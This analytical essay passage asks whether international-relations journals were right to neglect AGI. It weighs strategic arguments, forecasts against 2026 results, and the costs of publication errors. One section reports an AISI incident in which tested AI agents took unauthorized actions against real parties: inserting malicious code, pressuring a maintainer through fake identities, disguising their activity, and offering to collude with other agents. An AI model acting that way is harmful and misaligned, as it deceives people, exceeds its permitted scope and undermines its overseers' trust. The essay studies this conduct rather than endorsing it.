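| Forum | Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, International Studies Review | Payne's essay on machines that make strategy |
| Book review | Alnajar, Journal of Peace Research | Brands's thesis about American advantage in an AGI era |

The book review deals with AGI most directly, and its author was responding to claims that others had made in a book.

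### One argument under two assumptions

A conditional argument about AGI needs a definition of the term. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, another of the Perry World House essays, Lindsay (2025) points out that definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new, superintelligent form of life. Weisiger does not define the term.

His argument about countermeasures shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AGI makes the leader's military technology advance *k* times as fast as usual, while its rival continues at the usual pace for *L* years before getting AGI too. When the rival gets AGI, the leader is ahead by

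(*k* − 1) × *L* years of ordinary progress

Under cautious assumptions, AI reaches human level, doubles the pace of military research and spreads to the rival within six months. The lead is then (2 − 1) × 0.5 years, or half a year. The rival can copy or counter most new weapons before they decide a war, as both sides have done in Ukraine, so Weisiger's conclusion holds.

Suppose one country has an intelligence explosion that makes its research ten times as fast, the figure in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, and its rival needs three years to catch up. The lead is (10 − 1) × 3, or 27 years, which is about the lead Aschenbrenner attributes to the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. Weisiger accepts that unprepared armies learned from the later Iraq War not to fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. By his reasoning, the rival would probably lose such a war.

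| Question | Human-level AI that spreads within months | Intelligence explosion in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Do countermeasures arrive in time? | Usually | Often too late |
| Can enemies exploit the AI's blind spots? | Probably | Perhaps only briefly, if the AI corrects itself quickly |
| Does nuclear deterrence survive? | Almost certainly | Uncertain, and mostly a question for engineers |
| Does a rival have reason to attack first? | Little, because it will soon catch up | Much more, if it notices in time |
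| Is a conquered country hard to govern? | Yes | Probably, unless AI greatly improves persuasion and surveillance |

The question of whether a state would attack first matters most for policy. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Weisiger's reassuring conclusion about preventive war therefore holds under the cautious assumption but may fail under the other.

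Officials who want to act on such an argument still need a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading country has a 1 percent chance of lasting dominance if AI spreads quickly and a 40 percent chance if there is an intelligence explosion in one country. Its overall chance of dominance is about 3 percent if the explosion has a 5 percent probability, and about 20 percent if the explosion has a 50 percent probability. The conditional argument supplies the chance of dominance in each scenario, but the probability of an explosion has to come from a judgment about the technology.

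An author could show this dependence by stating how capable the AI is, how fast it improves and how soon rivals obtain it, then repeating the analysis with other values. Reviewers could check each version without believing any of them. They could also see which conclusions hold in every version, such as the difficulty of governing a conquered country, and which depend on a single assumption about speed.

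## Whether the journals filtered out hype or missed a real change

Editors who published nothing on AGI saved space for better work if AGI is a fantasy, but if it is plausible, they left an important subject to authors whose work no IR referee had seen. Deciding between these views requires asking three questions that can have different answers: whether the technical forecasts were right, whether the strategic conclusions were right, and whether the subject deserved study in any case.

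### The case that the journals filtered out hype

Jon Lindsay, who co-wrote one of the few articles on AI in *International Security*, argues in a November 2025 essay for Perry World House that stories about AGI contradict themselves, serve the people who tell them, and distract from ordinary problems.

Lindsay's example of contradiction is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. They expect AI both to determine order in the world and to destabilize it. They also expect that leaders won't be able to trust their best intelligence, but that machines will kill with little uncertainty. In classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove any statement. Lindsay thinks AGI stories are persuasive for a similar reason, since an author with incompatible assumptions can reach any conclusion he likes.

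The passages are less contradictory than Lindsay suggests. A missile can hit exactly where it is aimed even when its owner is wrong about what is there, and the atomic bomb both reordered world politics and made it more dangerous. His complaint is fairer when authors change what AGI can do from one page to the next. Fearon also objected to this, and a good reviewer would make such an author choose one set of capabilities.

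Lindsay's point about motive is stronger, because promises of paradise and warnings of extinction can both help to sell AI. He cites forecasts that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, much of it encouraged by hopes of AGI. Leading AI companies also call for safety rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and arms manufacturers gain from warnings that China might win the AI race.

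O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, takes the argument about motive furthest in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from present harms such as worker surveillance and biased algorithms. Since the middle of the twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks such a date suits companies because it is close enough to justify huge investment but far enough away to put off accountability. He also criticizes universities for setting up research centres on AI safety and existential risk, which he says draw young scholars away from studying present harms. If he is right, the IR journals resisted a fashion that other academics followed.

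Lindsay calls this kind of exaggeration securitization, the presentation of an issue as an urgent threat. He compares it with cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic war has often overshadowed espionage, a much more common problem. But securitization theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat and does not establish whether the threat is real. Governments also securitized nuclear weapons, which were a real threat.

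A commercial motive makes a statement weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose a company would have a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is near if this were true, and an 80 percent chance if it were not. Someone who gave the claim a 10 percent chance before the announcement should raise that to only about 11 percent. Reviewers could reasonably ignore what executives say about AGI, but they would still have to look at other evidence.

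It is also unclear whether frightening stories about AI help sell it. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new name "super intelligence" as part of an effort by President Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image. They would have less need for a new name if frightening stories were good for business, although a story that alarms voters may still attract investors.

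Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, a stricter standard than most. His reason is that computers do not care about anything. Armed forces can automate sensors and weapons, but he thinks the judgment that connects them depends on goals, values and meanings that only people have.

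He would rather study governments that overestimate AI and blunder into long wars, officers who come to depend on it, and armies that buy machines instead of training people. He also worries that the AI boom will end in a financial crisis. These subjects suit IR journals better than AGI does, because scholars can already collect evidence on most of them.

### The case that the journals missed a real change

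O'Sullivan also provides some of the best evidence against the journals. He lists government actions on future AI as evidence that speculation had captured policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of very large models to share technical information with the US government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks, and the European Union included risks from the most capable models in its AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but by then three major governments had acted on ideas that the leading IR journals had not examined.

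Officials got their strategic advice on AGI from outside the journals, for example from RAND's list of five security problems, which no outside IR referee is known to have reviewed. Companies also acted on ideas about AGI. According to O'Sullivan, Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, whose stated purpose is to build AGI.

An idea can be false even if governments act on it. In the 1930s British officials planned for mass panic under bombing, partly because of theories like Douhet's, but the panic did not happen. Scholars should test the ideas that officials believe, because a false theory of AGI could lead a government to start a needless race or attack a rival's data centres.

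IR scholars could have tested the dominance claim much sooner. Fearon's chapter on nuclear deterrence appeared eleven years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it relies mainly on the logic of deterrence and on how states hide their weapons. Scholars understood both well in 2014, and neither required new evidence about AI. A lack of data is therefore a weak defense against Gunitsky's complaint that almost nobody in the field was asking about AI and human survival.

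This case is weakest in assuming that officials would have listened. They might have preferred short reports from RAND even if International Organization had published ten articles on AGI. Still, those reports could have cited better research, and their critics could have found the objections more easily.

### Whether the technical forecasts were right

So far, people who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18.

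Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to emphasize forecasts that were too cautious. But he also reports his own errors. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

| Forecast | Expected date or result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
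| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* scenario: score on a standard coding test | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Did not happen |

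Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

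Other forecasts were too early. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI companies automate all their coding and then reach superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that its measurable parts were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. Revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted, while AI sped up software research less than they had expected.

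*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less favourable tally, with only one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Musk's prediction, one about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Five famous predictions are too few to support much of a conclusion. The method also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was closer to being right than his failing grade suggests.

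None of this shows that AGI is near. Lindsay expected AI to beat people at many specific tasks, and no system has met his standard of exceeding human ability in every area. But his comparison with chess and Go has become less convincing, because a chess program could only play chess, while general-purpose models now prove theorems, write software and, as a British test found in July, invent false identities to deceive people. If Lindsay's "approximately zero" means one in a thousand, raising his estimate to 50 percent would take evidence about a thousand times likelier if AGI is coming than if it is not. That is a lot of confidence for a forecast reaching to 2041, given how often the experts Tetlock studied wrongly ruled events out.

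Journals would have been a poor place to publish forecasts of specific dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their estimates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that their original method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace the engineers. At *International Security*'s usual pace, an article submitted in January with the late-2029 estimate would have come out after both revisions.

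### Whether the strategic conclusions were right

Success in mathematics is weak evidence of military power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he is confident that people could build on the ideas in them. AI improves quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check in advance that a surprise attack will destroy every nuclear submarine.

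The claim that AI will transform the economy is also unsettled. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. The dominance claim is untested because it concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research and one state pulls far ahead. The survival of nuclear deterrence in 2026 is therefore not evidence for or against it.

There is more evidence on loss of control. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took actions against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by several models at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

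In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it left behind.

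AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. Mistakes in some instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within its intended limits. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the faulty instructions do not explain all of this behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

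The agents may also have thought the people were part of a simulation. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how much failures in the model itself had contributed. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

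The incident supports one premise of the loss-of-control argument, that an AI without malice can work around limits set by humans to complete a task. It was not a loss of control, since AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm and nothing in its account suggests that the agents resisted.

Lindsay could also claim the incident as support for his view. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so staff noticed the problem only through general security monitoring. These are ordinary organizational failures, the kind he wants scholars to study. However, AISI grew out of the taskforce that O'Sullivan criticizes for concentrating on hypothetical risks, and in July it found a real instance of one.

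The agreement between the United States and China in September is weaker evidence of a real change than the talks' name suggests. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments will hold regular talks on risks and benefits and open a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it was using Trump's preferred name for all AI. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reports that Trump ordered officials to use the term in government documents on 22 September, three days before the White House announced the agreement. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions only a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

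The name therefore does not show that either government expects superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It will also complicate counting journal articles by searching for that word, since an article on American policy may now use it for a chatbot.

The incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up matters more than the name of their "super intelligence" dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House has not said what counts as an incident. IR scholars could help to define the term, since they have studied crisis communication since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". The agreement is evidence that both governments worry about accidents or misunderstandings involving AI, but not that they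 accept the dominance claim.

### Whether the subject was worth studying either way

A subject can deserve research even if the most dramatic claims about it are false. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Dispatch commentary republished by CNAS, holds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether humans could control it, and argues that policymakers must weigh the risks anyway.

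IR journals need a better reason to cover AGI than that nobody can rule it out. Nobody can rule out an alien invasion either, and the journals should not devote an issue to that. AGI differs because companies are spending enormous sums on it and governments already make policy with it in mind, and those decisions have consequences even if AGI never arrives. A mistaken belief about AGI could start a war, as Mueller argues, or investors might lose faith in it and set off the financial crisis that Lindsay fears. Lindsay's own list of dangers therefore includes several good reasons to study what people believe about AGI.

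That still leaves open how much space the journals should have given it, and on what terms.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Reviewers who accept more true claims usually accept more false ones too. Suppose authors submit 1,000 dramatic claims about technology, of which 20 are true, and reviewers accept 80 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. The journals would then publish 16 true claims and 98 false ones. Only 14 percent of the published claims would be true, even though the reviewers judged most of the submitted claims correctly.

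The best standard depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *M* is the cost of missing a true claim and *F* is the cost of publishing a false one, publishing is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If printing a false claim and leaving out a true one are equally harmful, a journal should print a claim only if it is more likely true than false. If leaving out a true claim is ten times as harmful, a probability above 9 percent is enough. If it is fifty times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2 percent, which is the share of true claims among all the claims considered.

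The table compares four standards on the assumption that strict reviewers pass 40 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones, and that lenient reviewers pass 95 and 40 percent. Each false claim published carries a penalty of 1, and the last four columns show the total penalty when each missed true claim carries a penalty of 1, 10, 50 or 200.

| Standard | True published | False published | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 200 |
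|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | **20** | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Strict | 8 | 10 | 22 | **130** | 610 | 2,410 |
| Moderate | 16 | 98 | 102 | 138 | **298** | 898 |
| Lenient | 19 | 392 | 393 | 402 | 442 | **592** |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. Rejecting everything is best when the mistakes are equally bad, and the lenient standard is best when a miss is 200 times as bad.

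People who take loss of control seriously will say that missing a true warning about it could do far more harm than publishing any bad article. But a false article can also do great harm. If a leading journal wrongly reported that the first state to build AGI would rule the world, the journal's reputation might help persuade a government to race or to attack. Raising *F* as well as *M* moves the threshold back up.

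When a journal misses a claim, it also does less harm if people can read the claim elsewhere. Most of the well-known arguments about AGI reached officials through books, magazines and think tanks, so a journal that rejected one did not suppress it. Readers did lose the chance to see the argument after experts had criticized and improved it.

Journals also have limited space. The 114 claims that pass the moderate standard would fill International Security for almost six years.

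The proportion of true claims matters as much as the consequences of reviewers' mistakes. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were true instead of 20, the same reviewers would publish 160 true claims and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of the published claims would be true. Nobody knows the real proportion for claims about AGI. But the results of 2025 and 2026 are a reason to raise our estimate for claims about what AI will be able to do, and a much weaker reason to raise it for claims about who would win a war. Reviewers might now be wrong to reject a technical premise that they were right to reject as too speculative in 2015.

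### Whether critical tests would have avoided the trade-off

Besides printing a claim or ignoring it, journals can publish an article that tests it. The value of an article asking whether AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence depends more on the quality of its test than on whether the answer is yes or no.

Suppose the journals publish tests of 50 of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random, and the tests are only as accurate as the reviewers, supporting 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. About 45 of the 50 articles (90 percent) would then be correct, mostly because they reject false claims. When the journals publish only the claims that pass review, 14 percent of the articles are correct.

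However, only about 14 percent of the five or six claims that the tests support would be true, the same share as before, so officials who remember only the alarming verdicts would be no better informed. But the tests help readers who also learn which claims failed, and those readers could use the published reasoning to correct a mistaken verdict later.

A test can also falsely reassure people, because in the example one true claim in five fails. If an article in a leading journal had wrongly concluded that AI would never deceive people to finish a task, AISI might have taken even fewer precautions in July. Critical articles would need to state what their conclusions depend on.

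Editors would still have to decide which claims deserve a test. That is easier than deciding whether to publish the claims themselves, because editors can see that powerful people are acting on a claim without believing it themselves. By 2023, powerful people were acting on claims about advanced AI, and the dominance claim became an obvious candidate for a test once people in Washington had read Aschenbrenner's essays and RAND's list.

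Such articles would have fit the stated aims of International Security and Security Studies. An author could have met even World Politics' stricter rules on evidence by studying how states lost technological leads in the past, or what officials believed about AGI and where they got their ideas.

Lindsay writes that "nobody has time" to examine all the assumptions in AGI stories properly, and that he could not do it in a short essay. A full-length journal article could examine at least a few of them. But editors at the five journals may never have received a serious test of an AGI claim.
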